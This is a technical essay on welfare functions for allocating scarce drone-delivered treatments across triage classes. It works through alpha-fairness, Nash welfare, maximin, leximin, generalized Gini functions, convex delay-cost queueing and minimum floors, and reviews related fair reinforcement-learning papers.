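In whole patients, α = 0.5 gives eight, three and one treatments, α = 1 gives six, four and two, and α = 2 gives five, four and three. These are graduated splits that no weighted sum could single out. As α grows, the power 1/α shrinks towards zero and the weights stop mattering. More equal splits save fewer people. Without treatment 15 patients would survive, and the twelve treatments save another 6.8 under the weighted sum, 5.4 at α = 1 and 4.3 at equal rates.

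No class gets zero in this table when α is above 0, because the slope of f grows without limit near zero. With α = 1, extra service to a stable class adds 10 per unit to welfare when the class's rate is 0.1, and 1,000 per unit when its rate is 0.001. However large the critical class's weight is, extra service adds more welfare if it goes to the stable class once the stable class's rate is low enough.

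Concavity alone does not ensure that every class receives something. The function ln(x + 0.4) is strictly concave and satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, but its slope at zero is only 2.5. With the same weights, it gives the allocation (0.8, 0.4, 0), which leaves the stable class with nothing.

When α is 1 or more, the score falls to minus infinity as x approaches zero for any class. If one class is out of the drones' range, every allocation scores minus infinity, so the function can't be used to rank them. Values of α between 0 and 1 avoid this because x^(1−α) is 0 at x = 0, while the slope there is still unlimited.

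The weights also have to multiply f(xᵢ), not xᵢ. A designer who already has a weighted reward might apply the logarithm to each class's weighted return. But ln(pᵢxᵢ) equals ln pᵢ + ln xᵢ, so the weights only add a constant, and the best allocation is 0.4 for every class. At α = 2, weighting the returns reverses the priority order and gives (0.30, 0.37, 0.53), because multiplying the critical class's return by three makes that class count as better off than it is.

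*Joint Optimization of User Association and Resource Allocation for Load Balancing* (2025) expresses priority by giving each user of a wireless network a separate α. If each user's welfare term keeps the usual form, the effect depends on the units of x, the amount received. Suppose two classes of ten patients share six treatments, with α = 2 for critical patients and α = 1 for stable ones. The best split is about 4.2 critical and 1.8 stable treatments if x is the service rate, but two critical and four stable if x is the number of treatments. This happens because a higher α raises the slope of the welfare term where x is below 1 and lowers it where x is above 1. Individual values of α are therefore a risky way to encode triage levels.

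### When neglect leaves a class well off

All of this changes if well-being means the chance of survival, which treatment raises only from 0.9 to 0.98 for a stable patient. Under the sum of logarithms, the value of slightly more service to a class is the gain from treatment divided by the class's current chance of survival. For the stable class, this value starts at 0.08 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.09. For the urgent class, it starts at 0.8. For the critical class, it starts at 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and is still 0.86 when the last patient gets treatment.

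The drones therefore treat all ten critical patients, then two urgent ones, and stop. This allocation, (1, 0.2, 0), maximises the weighted sum of service rates, whether the classes are weighted 3, 2 and 1 or not at all.

Raising α doesn't help the stable class. Critical patients gain 7.5 times as much from treatment as stable ones, and urgent patients gain five times as much. Neither class can rise above 0.9, where untreated stable patients already are, so a higher α only lowers the stable class's relative priority. Stable patients get no treatment until the drones have reached all twenty critical and urgent patients. A designer starting from equally weighted logarithms would have to raise the stable class's weight to nearly eight times that of the other two to change this.

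A concave function thus protects a class only if neglect makes that class badly off on the measure of well-being the function uses. This may not be a defect. A prioritarian who cares about survival would say that the stable patients are the best off and have no claim to a drone that could save someone else. A designer who thinks every patient has some claim to be seen, whatever the prognosis, would have to include that claim in the measure of well-being.

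The choice of zero for the measure matters most. Suppose the designer counts only the survival gain from treatment, so that an untreated class is at zero. The three levels are then 0.6x_C, 0.4x_U and 0.08x_S. Logarithms turn these constant factors into added constants, which don't affect the ranking of allocations, so maximising the unweighted sum of logarithms now gives 0.4 to every class. The medical facts are the same as before, but zero now represents the outcome without treatment instead of certain death.

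Priority can also shift when patients' prospects change. If long neglect cut an untreated stable patient's chance of survival to 0.3, while treatment still raised it to 0.98, maximising the unweighted sum of logarithms of survival would give treated shares of (0.74, 0, 0.46). Almost half the stable class would be treated. None of the urgent class would be, because its untreated chance of survival, 0.5, would now be higher than the stable class's. A prioritarian objective therefore responds to deterioration without anyone relabelling the patients, but it can deny treatment to a whole class that is well enough off without it.

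### Delay costs that rise with waiting

Operations researchers reach a similar result by studying delay. If the cost of waiting rises at an increasing rate, well-being falls at an increasing rate. In *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, Van Mieghem (1994) studies a server with several classes of jobs, where a class k job that spends time t in the system incurs a convex cost Cₖ(t), so each extra hour costs at least as much as the one before. For the job that has waited longest in each class, his *generalized c-mu rule* multiplies the current cost of another hour's delay by the rate at which the server can finish such jobs. The server then works on the class with the highest product.

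If the cost per hour is constant, this is the ordinary c-mu rule, which ranks classes in a fixed order. If it rises with waiting, a neglected class moves up the order. Van Mieghem cites manufacturers who break their own priority rules to rush orders that have waited too long as evidence that real delay costs accelerate. He proves that the rule minimizes total cost in the limit as a system approaches full capacity, for many patterns of arrivals and for several equal servers. The rule uses only waiting times and service speeds, so it requires no forecast of arrivals.

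The class weights behave much as they do under alpha-fairness. Suppose a patient who has waited time t incurs a penalty of p × t^β for another hour, where p is the class weight and β sets how steeply the penalty rises with t. With equal service speeds, the rule keeps this penalty roughly equal across classes, so waiting times are proportional to p^(−1/β). If critical patients have weight 3 and stable patients weight 1, stable patients wait three times as long as critical ones at β = 1, about 1.7 times as long at β = 2, and hardly any longer when β is very large.

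The weakness carries over too: a class that loses nothing by waiting goes last.

At β = 1 and equal speeds, the rule is the accumulating-priority scheme already described. *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins, 2013) traces it to a 1964 proposal by Leonard Kleinrock for scheduling computer jobs. Kleinrock showed that by choosing how fast each class accumulates priority, an operator can get any ratio between the classes' average waits, up to the ratio a strict order would produce.

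Hospitals need more than average waiting times because their targets concern the patients who wait longest. Under Canada's five-level triage scale, for example, hospitals should see 95% of "emergency" patients within 15 minutes and 80% of "not urgent" patients within two hours. Stanford and colleagues derive the full distribution of waiting times, which lets a manager check such targets directly.

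Their example covers only the two lowest levels. One patient of each kind arrives every 25 minutes on average, and treatment takes 10 minutes on average, so the server is busy 80% of the time. The target for the higher level is to see 85% of patients within an hour. The hospital meets this target as long as the lower level accumulates priority a little less than half as fast as the higher one, and it meets the lower level's two-hour target at practically any rate. When arrivals rise by 12.5%, the load reaches 90% and no rate meets both targets, because accumulating priority only redistributes delay.

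Their formulas assume that the server can keep up with demand in the long run. A rough calculation suggests what happens when it can't. Suppose critical and stable patients each arrive as fast as a single drone can treat patients, so demand is twice capacity, and nobody leaves the queue untreated. Under strict priority, the drone treats every critical patient and no stable ones. If critical patients instead accumulate priority three times as fast as stable ones, their wait grows by 15 minutes every hour and the stable patients' wait by 45 minutes. Each hour the drone therefore treats 45 minutes' worth of critical arrivals and 15 minutes' worth of stable ones. Waits keep growing in both classes, but every patient is eventually treated.

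### Learning a policy for a concave objective

Queueing rules depend on simple models of arrivals and service. Learning agents don't need such models, but a concave objective makes learning harder. Standard algorithms use the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This works for a sum of returns but not for the logarithm of a return, because how much one more delivery to a class adds depends on that class's return over the whole episode.

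Ju and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation. They describe a policy by the probability that it reaches each state and takes each action there at each step. Every user's expected return is a linear function of these probabilities, so finding the fairest policy means maximizing a concave function under linear constraints, which standard solvers can do efficiently. (Their objective applies f to expected returns, and this is not the same as averaging the fairness of individual episodes.)

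When the agent doesn't know its environment, the algorithm estimates it from experience. Before each episode, the algorithm computes the best policy for the most favourable environment consistent with the data, which encourages the agent to explore.

They prove that the algorithm's *regret*, its total shortfall in the fairness score over K episodes compared with the best policy, grows no faster than about

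C × H² × N × S × √(A × K),

ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, N the number of users, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Since the total grows with the square root of K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

For alpha-fairness, the constant C equals ε^(−α), where ε is a positive lower bound on every user's return under every policy. Ju and colleagues guarantee this bound by assuming that each reward is at least ε/H. A stable class starved of drone visits would earn nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover the ordinary triage reward. The guarantee also weakens quickly as ε falls. With ε = 0.01, C is 100 at α = 1 and 10,000 at α = 2. Ju and colleagues remark that C falls as α rises, but that is true only if ε is greater than 1. For maximin, C is 1/N and the proof needs no lower bound on returns.

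A designer could meet the assumption by adding a small constant to every class's return, but the constant also limits the welfare function's slope at zero. In the triage problem with α = 1 and weights of 3, 2 and 1, a constant of 0.1 reduces the stable class's service rate from 0.2 to 0.15, and a constant of 0.4 reduces it to zero. The constant has to stay small compared with the service the designer wants to protect.

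For problems with too many states to list, Ju and colleagues use a policy gradient, which adjusts a neural network in small steps. Each step adds up the directions that would raise each user's return, with each direction multiplied by that user's return to the power −α. Suppose α = 1 and we add class weights of 3 for a critical class and 1 for a stable class. A critical class with a return of 0.9 would get a multiplier of 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3, and a stable class with a return of 0.1 would get 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. The stable class's multiplier would be three times as large despite its lower weight, and would shrink as its return rose.

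### The case for Nash welfare

There is an axiomatic reason to prefer the logarithm to other concave functions. Maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the returns, which economists call *Nash welfare*. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, propose four axioms for measuring the fairness of a policy and prove that, if every state offers at least four actions, only Nash welfare (or a measure that ranks policies identically) satisfies them all.

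Three of the axioms are versions of strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity. The fourth and most important, which Mandal and Gan call independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, makes the choice between two policies depend only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.

An example shows what this excludes. Policy A gives two users returns of 1 and 4, and policy B gives them 2 and 2.5. Dividing the second user's returns by four, as a change of units would, gives (1, 1) for A and (2, 0.625) for B and leaves each user's ratio between the policies unchanged. The minimum is higher under B in the original units (2 against 1) but higher under A in the new ones (1 against 0.625). A generalized Gini function with weights of 3 and 1 also switches from B to A. The product is higher under B in both cases (5 against 4, and 1.25 against 1). Alpha-fairness with α = 2 switches as well,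 so the theorem supports α = 1 in particular, not concave functions in general. The minimum also fails the Pareto axiom, while Gini welfare satisfies it.

How much this matters depends on whether the users' returns are comparable. If one user's return is in megabits and another's in minutes, it would be odd for the choice of units to decide the policy. But service rates and survival chances are comparable, and we find out which class is worse off by comparing them. Under the ratio axiom, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 in one class exactly cancels a fall from 1 to 0.5 in another, and a rise from 0.5 to 1 in the first class exactly cancels a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in the second. Someone who wants to favour the worst off more strongly than the axiom allows has good reason to reject it.

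The anonymity axiom causes a different problem. Mandal and Gan open with vaccine distribution, where they say the needs of vulnerable people should come first. But under their axioms, a vulnerable group can come first only if it has a lower return, because labelling it vulnerable has no effect. In the triage problem, with service rates as returns, their theorem supports (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The allocation (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) needs a weighted product with the class weights as exponents, which satisfies the other three axioms when all returns are positive but violates anonymity.

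Mandal and Gan also prove that the best policy under Nash welfare gives each of n users at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy. A similar argument covers class weights. If x* is the best allocation under the weighted sum of logarithms and x is any other feasible one, then

p₁x₁/x₁* + p₂x₂/x₂* + … + pₙxₙ/xₙ* ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

This rearranges the condition that Ju and colleagues give for weighted proportional fairness. No term on the left is negative, so no single term can exceed the total on the right. Each class therefore gets at least a fraction of the most it could get under any policy, and that fraction is its share of the total weight.

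For weights of 3, 2 and 1, the guaranteed shares are a half, a third and a sixth. In the triage problem, each class could have a service rate of 1 if the drones put it first, and the actual rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 all exceed their guarantees. The guarantee prevents any class from being starved of service, however scarce capacity is. If the measure is survival instead, the guarantee does not protect the stable class, because its untreated survival chance of 0.9 already far exceeds a sixth of 0.98.

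Mandal and Gan's regret bound for learning under Nash welfare grows roughly as H^(n+1), and they prove that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable. Their bounds for minimum and Gini welfare don't depend on n. Much of the difference comes from scale. A product of three returns that can each reach 100 can reach a million, so a small error in one return becomes a large error in the product. Ju and colleagues measure the same objective as a sum of logarithms and get a bound that grows only in proportion to N, though this requires the floor ε. They note that the two bounds are not comparable.

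### What the experiments covered

The experiments in Ju and colleagues are very small, with two users, two states, two actions, three steps per episode and random transitions. For each of the three objectives (maximin, logarithms and alpha-fairness), the main algorithm came very close to the best policy after about 550 episodes, and the policy gradient did so within 1,000 iterations. Every true reward was at least 0.15, so both users were guaranteed some reward whatever the agent did. The results are therefore evidence that the algorithms converge, but they provide little evidence about protection from neglect.

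These experiments did not use unequal class weights either. Ju and colleagues define the weighted objective, then set every weight to 1. Mandal and Gan offer theorems instead of experiments, and their axioms exclude class weights. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) extends alpha-fairness to teams whose agents update their policies one after another, and also defines the function without class weights.

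Work on allocating resources as requests arrive comes closer, although it doesn't involve reinforcement learning. The experiments in *Online Allocation with Multi-Class Arrivals* (2025) compare classes that place different values on the same resource. Rules designed for fairness gave the classes nearly equal shares, while rules designed for efficiency gave more to the classes with high valuations. Strengthening one of the fairness measures raised the share of the low-valuation classes and reduced total utility, which is the direction the triage table predicts. However, a valuation measures how much a class benefits from the resource rather than how much priority someone has assigned to it.

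*Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) uses unequal priority weights as probabilities. The system accepts a request from group i with probability βᵢ and turns the rest away before allocating anything. With a weight of one third, some stable patients would remain eligible however busy the drones were, but the system would refuse two in three of them even when drones were idle. Weighted alpha-fairness would send those drones out, because extra service to any class always raises the objective's score. That trained drones would settle near (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) under such an objective is still only a prediction from the mathematics.

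## Maximin, leximin and rank-weighted welfare

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the lowest level of well-being in each. It therefore gives the worst-off absolute priority, meaning that no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to them. Alpha-fairness approaches maximin as α grows.

### Absolute priority for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of this idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. He meant this principle for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions such as dispatching medicine, but engineers have borrowed it.

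One advantage of maximin is that it requires little information. A designer needs to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much, so there is no α to choose. Maximin also never harms one group just to make the numbers equal. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about prediction models. A designer who requires equal error rates for all groups may have to raise one group's error rate without helping anybody. Minimizing the highest error rate avoids this, and leaves no group with a higher error rate than it would have under the equal-rates requirement.

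They argue for leximin on the grounds that concern for the disadvantaged shouldn't stop at the worst-off group, since models that are equally good for that group may be very different for the others.

In the triage problem with twelve treatments, maximin and leximin both give every class a service rate of 0.4, whatever the class weights.

If well-being means the chance of survival, the critical class starts at the bottom and the drones treat its members until they are as well off as the urgent ones. This happens when

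0.1 + 0.6x_C = 0.5 + 0.4x_U, with x_C + x_U = 1.2.

The solution is (0.88, 0.32, 0). Critical and urgent patients both have a 0.628 chance of survival. The stable class gets nothing because its chance of survival is already 0.9 without treatment, so even absolute priority for the worst-off doesn't protect a class just because it has the lowest priority.

The weighted sum of service rates gave (1, 0.2, 0), which leaves urgent patients at 0.58. Maximin raises that minimum by moving 1.2 treatments from the critical class to the urgent class, which lowers the expected number of survivors by about 0.25.

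Maximin and leximin agree here but differ when capacity is less tight. Suppose the drones could deliver 25 treatments. Critical patients would be at 0.7 after full treatment, and the minimum would stay at 0.7 as long as at least five urgent patients were treated too. The maximin score is then the same whether or not the drones deliver the other ten treatments. Under leximin, they treat the five remaining urgent patients and then five stable ones. Similarly, if one class is out of range, the lowest service rate is zero under every policy, so every policy has the same maximin score, while leximin still divides the service evenly between the classes the drones can reach.

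Leximin shares the main drawback of absolute priority, which is that it ignores the size of a benefit. Suppose treatment raised a critical patient's chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.15. Under leximin the drones would still treat all ten critical patients and then two urgent ones, for an average of 1.3 extra survivors. Treating ten urgent patients and two critical ones would give an average of 4.1.

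### Weights that follow rank

The generalized Gini function gives the worst-off strong but limited priority. For D users it is

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_D u₍D₎,

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest level of well-being, u₍₂₎ the second lowest and so on. The rank weights are positive, decrease from w₁ to w_D and sum to 1. Siddique and colleagues list the rules it approaches as the weights become more extreme:

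| Rank weights | Rule in the limit |
|---|---|
| All equal | Average well-being |
| First weight 1, the rest 0 | Maximin |
| First weight close to 1, the rest small and equal | Maximin with a small bonus for total well-being |
| Each weight vastly larger than the next | Leximin |

On service rates, any strictly decreasing weights select 0.4 for every class, because the total is fixed and equality costs nothing. On survival, equality has a price. At the maximin allocation, critical and urgent patients are both at 0.628. Moving one treatment from the urgent class to the critical class lowers urgent survival by 0.04 and raises critical survival by 0.06. The urgent class is now the lowest, so the score changes by

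0.06w₂ − 0.04w₁.

If w₁ is more than 1.5 times w₂, the move lowers the score and the maximin allocation is best. If w₁ is less than 1.5 times w₂, the best allocation jumps to (1, 0.2, 0). With weights in the ratio 3:2:1, w₁ is exactly 1.5 times w₂, so these two allocations tie with every allocation between them. Unweighted alpha-fairness makes the same change gradually. The critical class's service rate starts to fall from 1 once α passes about 2.2, and approaches 0.88 as α grows.

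Gini functions accept negative numbers, which is a practical advantage in machine learning. Rewards for traffic lights, for example, are usually minus the waiting time. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply alpha-fairness directly in two of their three main test domains because of negative rewards.

### Early training methods and results

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted standard learning algorithms to this objective in two ways. The first modifies a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return that will follow each possible action. The modified network estimates a separate return for each user and picks the action whose list of returns has the highest Gini score. When the environment is random, this targets the average of the Gini scores across possible next states, while the intended objective is the Gini score of the average returns. The average of the scores is never higher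 than the score of the averages because the Gini function is concave, so the algorithm optimizes a lower bound on the intended objective.

The second method is a policy gradient that targets the intended objective directly. It works like the one for alpha-fairness, except that each user's multiplier is their current rank weight. When two users swap ranks, they also swap weights. The multiplier depends only on rank, so a class in last place gets the same multiplier whether it is just behind the others or receives nothing. Under alpha-fairness, the multiplier would keep growing as the class's return fell.

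Siddique and colleagues also showed that the best policy may have to randomize. If one drone can make one trip and two equally sick patients are waiting, flipping a fair coin gives each patient an expected service rate of 0.5, while any fixed choice leaves one of them with a rate of 0.

They tested the methods on the management of sea otters and the abalone they eat, on traffic lights at one intersection, and on bandwidth for 16 computers in a data centre. The rank weights halved from each user to the next. In all three domains, the Gini-trained policies had higher Gini scores and less variation between users than the same algorithms trained on a plain average. Because the Gini score was the training objective, the higher scores mostly confirm that training worked. Greater equality came with lower total animal density and a slightly longer average waiting time at the intersection.

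Zimmer and colleagues extended the approach to teams whose members act on their own observations. Each agent has two networks. A self-oriented network learns to serve the agent's own users. A team-oriented network receives the first network's output and the neighbours' estimated returns, and learns to raise everyone's welfare. Agents start with the self-oriented network and switch completely to the team-oriented one by the middle of training. The reasoning is that an agent must know how to produce benefits before it can learn to share them.

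One test was a game in which ten players collect resources and become larger and faster with each one, so early luck compounds. The two-network design produced a higher total and a more equal distribution than a single network trained on the same welfare function. It also reached the lowest waiting times on a three-by-three grid of intersections. In the data centre, a fixed policy that gave every host the same bandwidth was the most equal, but its total bandwidth was lower than that of most of the learned policies.

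The method assumes that each user's return depends on only one agent. This suits intersections with one controller each, but not a fleet in which any drone can serve any patient.

### Policies that remember and policies that randomize

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one network that takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change them after training instead of having to fix them beforehand. They argue that the fairest policy under a Gini function is always optimal for some ordinary weighted sum.

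This is true only if policies may randomize. If three fixed policies give two users returns of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4), a Gini function with a large first weight ranks the third highest, but no weighted sum does. A coin toss between the first two gives (1.5, 1.5), which is better for both users than the third policy and is optimal for equal weights. Even then, the weighted sum can't distinguish the fair policy from unfair ones. In the triage problem, survival weights of 2 for critical, 3 for urgent and 1 for stable patients make the maximin allocation optimal, but every other division of the twelve treatments between critical and urgent patients is equally good under those weights.

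The 2026 paper also lets the policy consider what each user has already received. In its example, two users have collected 10 and 0, and the rank weights are 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other. One action adds (0, 10) and the other adds (5, 5). If only future rewards count, the first action scores 2 and the even split scores 5. If totals count, the first action gives (10, 10) and scores 10, while the even split gives (15, 5) and scores 7. A dispatcher that ignores past deliveries could therefore keep dividing new ones evenly while an old gap persists.

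In tests on animal conservation, resource gathering and web advertising, adding memory raised the welfare scores, and adding randomization raised them further. In the resource-gathering test, the version with both features had the best score because it collected more overall, even though it had more variation between the three resources than the simpler versions. The approach covers fairness between individual users, and the paper leaves fairness between groups to future work.

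### When a plain sum is already fair

A Gini objective may be unnecessary when users are identical. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) study many separate decision problems linked only by a shared resource, such as machines that share a repair crew. They prove that if the problems are identical, some policy that maximizes the plain average also maximizes every generalized Gini function.

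The proof starts from any policy and shuffles the users' names at random. Shuffling leaves the average unchanged but gives every user the same expected return. Because a Gini function is concave and doesn't depend on names, its score can't fall. So the designer can maximize the plain average and consider only policies that treat users according to their condition, not their identity. Among ten stable patients with the same prospects, the drones could work out how many to treat and then draw lots. This gives the patients equal chances, though only some will be treated.

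*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) extends the result to a larger family of welfare functions, including maximin and a rescaled version of alpha-fairness. It also adds a central platform with its own reward and applies the model to taxi dispatch and pricing in New York, where the welfare function covers drivers, not passengers.

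The result holds for patients within a class but not across classes. Critical and stable patients have different survival prospects, so swapping their names changes the problem. Class weights also violate the assumption that the welfare function does not depend on names. A Gini function therefore matters mainly when users differ, as they do across priority classes.

Helping whoever is worst off at each moment can be a bad way to raise the lowest long-run return. In the 2024 experiments, on a machine-replacement problem with limited repairs, always replacing the machine in the worst condition gave a Gini score of 5.84 for two machines, below the 9.67 for choosing at random. With five machines it scored 10.01, compared with 11.87 for replacing them in strict rotation, 12.96 for the learned policy and 13.77 for the best possible policy. A likely reason is that the worst-first rule keeps making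 replacements that aren't worth their cost.

### Counting important users more than once

In *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) try to combine rank weights with priority. Their motivating example is a network provider whose higher-paying customers are entitled to better service. Each user i gets an *importance weight* pᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. A user with twice the weight of another in effect counts as two users.

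To compute the score, sort the users from worst-off to best-off and place them along a line of length 1, where each user takes up a stretch equal to their importance weight. Let W be the function that joins the points

(0, 0), (1/D, w₁), (2/D, w₁ + w₂), …, (1, 1)

with straight lines. A user whose stretch runs from a to b gets the weight W(b) − W(a), and the score is the weighted sum of the users' well-being. If all users are equally important, this is the ordinary Gini function.

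In the paper's example, three users have importance weights of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 and well-being of 10, 5 and 15. The rank weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so W rises to 1/2 at one third of the line, 5/6 at two thirds and 1 at the end. The worst-off user is the second one, whose stretch runs from 0 to 1/6, and W(1/6) = 1/4. The first user's stretch runs from there to 5/6, where W is 11/12, so this user's weight is 2/3. The third user gets the remaining 1/12. The score is

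5 × 1/4 + 10 × 2/3 + 15 × 1/12 = 9.17,

as Yu and colleagues report. (They print the values of W at one third and two thirds as 1/6 and 1/2, which adds up the rank weights in reverse order and would give 10.83.)

Swapping the well-being of the second and third users leaves the score at 9.17, since they are equally important. Swapping the well-being of the first and second users lowers it to 6.25, because the most important user is now the worst off. The function therefore treats equally important users the same while still giving priority to more important ones.

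The trouble appears when service is scarce. In the triage problem, let the importance weights be 1/2 for critical, 1/3 for urgent and 1/6 for stable patients, in proportion to the class weights, and let the rank weights also be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Equal service rates of 0.4 score 0.40. Now take everything from the stable class and give the other two 0.6 each. The stable class is at the bottom with a weight of W(1/6) = 1/4, which leaves 3/4 for the others:

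1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45.

No other allocation scores as high; the graduated split (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), for example, scores 0.417. Maximizing a function designed for fairness therefore starves the lowest class, even when the measure is service rates, on which the stable class is the worst off.

The general condition is easy to derive. Write ω for the stable class's weight when it is at the bottom, s for its service rate and T for total capacity, and divide the rest equally between the other two classes. The score is

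ωs + (1 − ω)(T − s)/2.

The score rises with s if ω is greater than 1/3 and falls if ω is less than 1/3. In the second case, moving service away from the stable class improves the score until that class has nothing left or the other two are fully served. For an importance weight p of at most 1/3, ω equals 3pw₁, so the stable class loses service whenever pw₁ is below 1/9. If p is 1/6, preventing this requires a first rank weight w₁ above 2/3, but the halving weights that Yu and colleagues use in their experiments give only 4/7 for three users.

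The duplication causes this. Because the critical class counts as three people, one treatment there produces three units of benefit, compared with one in the stable class. Moving treatment between the classes therefore changes the total benefit, so it is not a pure transfer and the Pigou-Dalton principle doesn't protect the poorer class. Equal rates give the six imaginary people an average of 0.4, and starving the stable class raises it to 0.5. Rank weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 are too mild to outweigh that gain.

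With steeper rank weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best allocation moves straight from (0.6, 0.6, 0) to 0.4 for every class, and priority disappears. Because the function is piecewise linear, no choice of weights makes a compromise such as (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) the single best allocation. The plain weighted sum has the same limitation.

All of this is calculated from the definition rather than measured in trained agents. Yu and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging, but they tested something different. They used the same three domains as the 2020 study and averaged over ten runs. In the conservation problem, they gave sea otters an importance weight of 0.9 and abalone 0.1. Abalone would naturally be far more numerous, so the weights favoured the species that was otherwise worse off, and prioritising it also promoted equality. One algorithm brought the two densities almost level. In triage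 under scarcity, by contrast, the low-weight class risks having the least.

In the data centre, one host had a weight of 1/4 and the other fifteen had 1/20 each. Bandwidth was more equal among those fifteen than under standard training, as the principle of treating equals equally requires, though their minimum was lower. The traffic test came closest to the triage case. The northern approach's weight rose as high as 0.9, leaving 1/30 for each of the other three. By the calculation above, a weight that small would not protect an approach if green time could move freely between approaches. Drivers from directions with lower weights waited longer. But traffic from the south waited about as long as traffic from the north despite its lower weight, because each green phase serves both.

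### Why leximin is fragile under estimation error

Leximin needs no importance weights and never neglects the worst-off class to serve others. But it depends on exact ties, and a learning system has to estimate each class's well-being. Diana and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong with an example about the error rates of two classifiers, and the example translates directly into service rates.

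Suppose one dispatch policy gives three classes service rates of (0.5, 0.5, 1) and another gives (0.498, 1, 0.5). Leximin selects the first because its minimum is higher, and mixing in any amount of the second would lower that minimum. But suppose the designer underestimates the best possible minimum by 0.001 and accepts any policy that reaches 0.499. A half-and-half mixture, with rates of (0.499, 0.75, 0.75), now qualifies, and it wins the next comparison because its second-lowest rate is 0.75 rather than 0.5. The 0.001 error therefore lowers the third class's rate from 1 to 0.75 and raises the second's from 0.5 to 0.75.

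Simulations usually can't detect differences this small. With 1,000 independent patients, a measured service rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, eight times the gap between the two policies' minimums. The designer would know the worst-off class's rate fairly well but have little idea which of the other classes the exact leximin policy favours, and this problem gets worse with more classes.

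Diana and colleagues respond by redefining approximate leximin fairness. They accept a model if it meets the leximin requirements for some small amount of slack at each step, rather than requiring every sorted error rate to be close to its exact leximin value. They also replace limits on the error of the second-worst or third-worst group with limits on the combined error of the worst two, the worst three and so on, which are easier to optimize. They prove that a model that meets this definition on a large enough sample also approximately meets it in the population. Their results cover prediction from fixed data, not agents whose actions change what they observe next.

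A generalized Gini function avoids the problem in this example by making the priority finite. If each rank weight is half the previous one, the mixture scores higher than the first policy, and an error of 0.001 in any service rate does not change the choice. Each rank weight would have to be about 250 times the next for the first policy to score higher.

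## Minimum guarantees and penalties for unequal service

The welfare functions above combine priority and protection in one formula. A designer can also separate them by guaranteeing every class a minimum service rate, or *floor*, and dividing the remaining capacity according to the class weights. Clinicians can discuss a promise to treat at least two in ten stable patients as easily as weights, and they know from the promise the minimum share of those patients who will be treated.

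The closest view in philosophy is sufficientism, the threshold view listed earlier, also called sufficientarianism. In a well-known 1987 defence, Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether some have more than others. Sufficientism can rank outcomes in which some people stay below the threshold, because it favours the worse off among them. A floor written as a strict constraint is blunter, since it only separates acceptable allocations from unacceptable ones. If the floors add up to fifteen treatments and the drones can deliver twelve, every allocation is unacceptable and the rule gives no guidance.

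The result also depends on what the threshold measures. If "enough" means a 0.6 chance of survival, the critical class in the triage problem reaches it at a service rate of 0.83 and the urgent class at 0.25, which leaves slightly more than one treatment. Above the threshold only total survival counts, so the remainder also goes to the critical class. The final service rates are 0.95 for the critical class, 0.25 for the urgent class and 0 for the stable class. The stable class meets the threshold without treatment, so only a floor on service rates protects it.

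Health officials used a similar device, the *reserve system*, to ration care during the COVID-19 pandemic. In this system, the authority divides the available units into categories, each with its own priority ranking of patients (Aziz and Brandl, 2021, *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*). Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed the theory, and *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts how the systems' designers persuaded officials and medical ethicists to support and adopt them for vaccines and therapies.

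The order in which the authority fills the categories can change who gets treated. Suppose one unit is open to everyone and another is reserved for health workers, and the candidates, in order of medical priority, are a nurse, a teacher and a second nurse. If the hospital assigns the open unit first, the two nurses get treated. If it assigns the reserved unit first, the first nurse takes it and the teacher gets the open one, as if there were no reserve. Triage levels don't overlap, so the order makes no difference for them. Reserving two treatments for each class and giving the other six to critical patients first produces (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) in any order.

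### What a floor does to the other classes

The weighted sum 3x_C + 2x_U + x_S gives the same allocation if every class has a floor of 0.2. A floor for the stable class alone has a different effect:

| Floors | Critical | Urgent | Stable | Weighted sum | Expected survivors (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 | 21.8 |
| 0.2 for the stable class only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
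| 0.2 for every class | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 20.8 |

The single floor moves the starvation to the urgent class. Under a linear objective, the two treatments for stable patients come from the lowest-weighted class without a floor. A designer who adds a floor for only one neglected class will probably cause another to be neglected.

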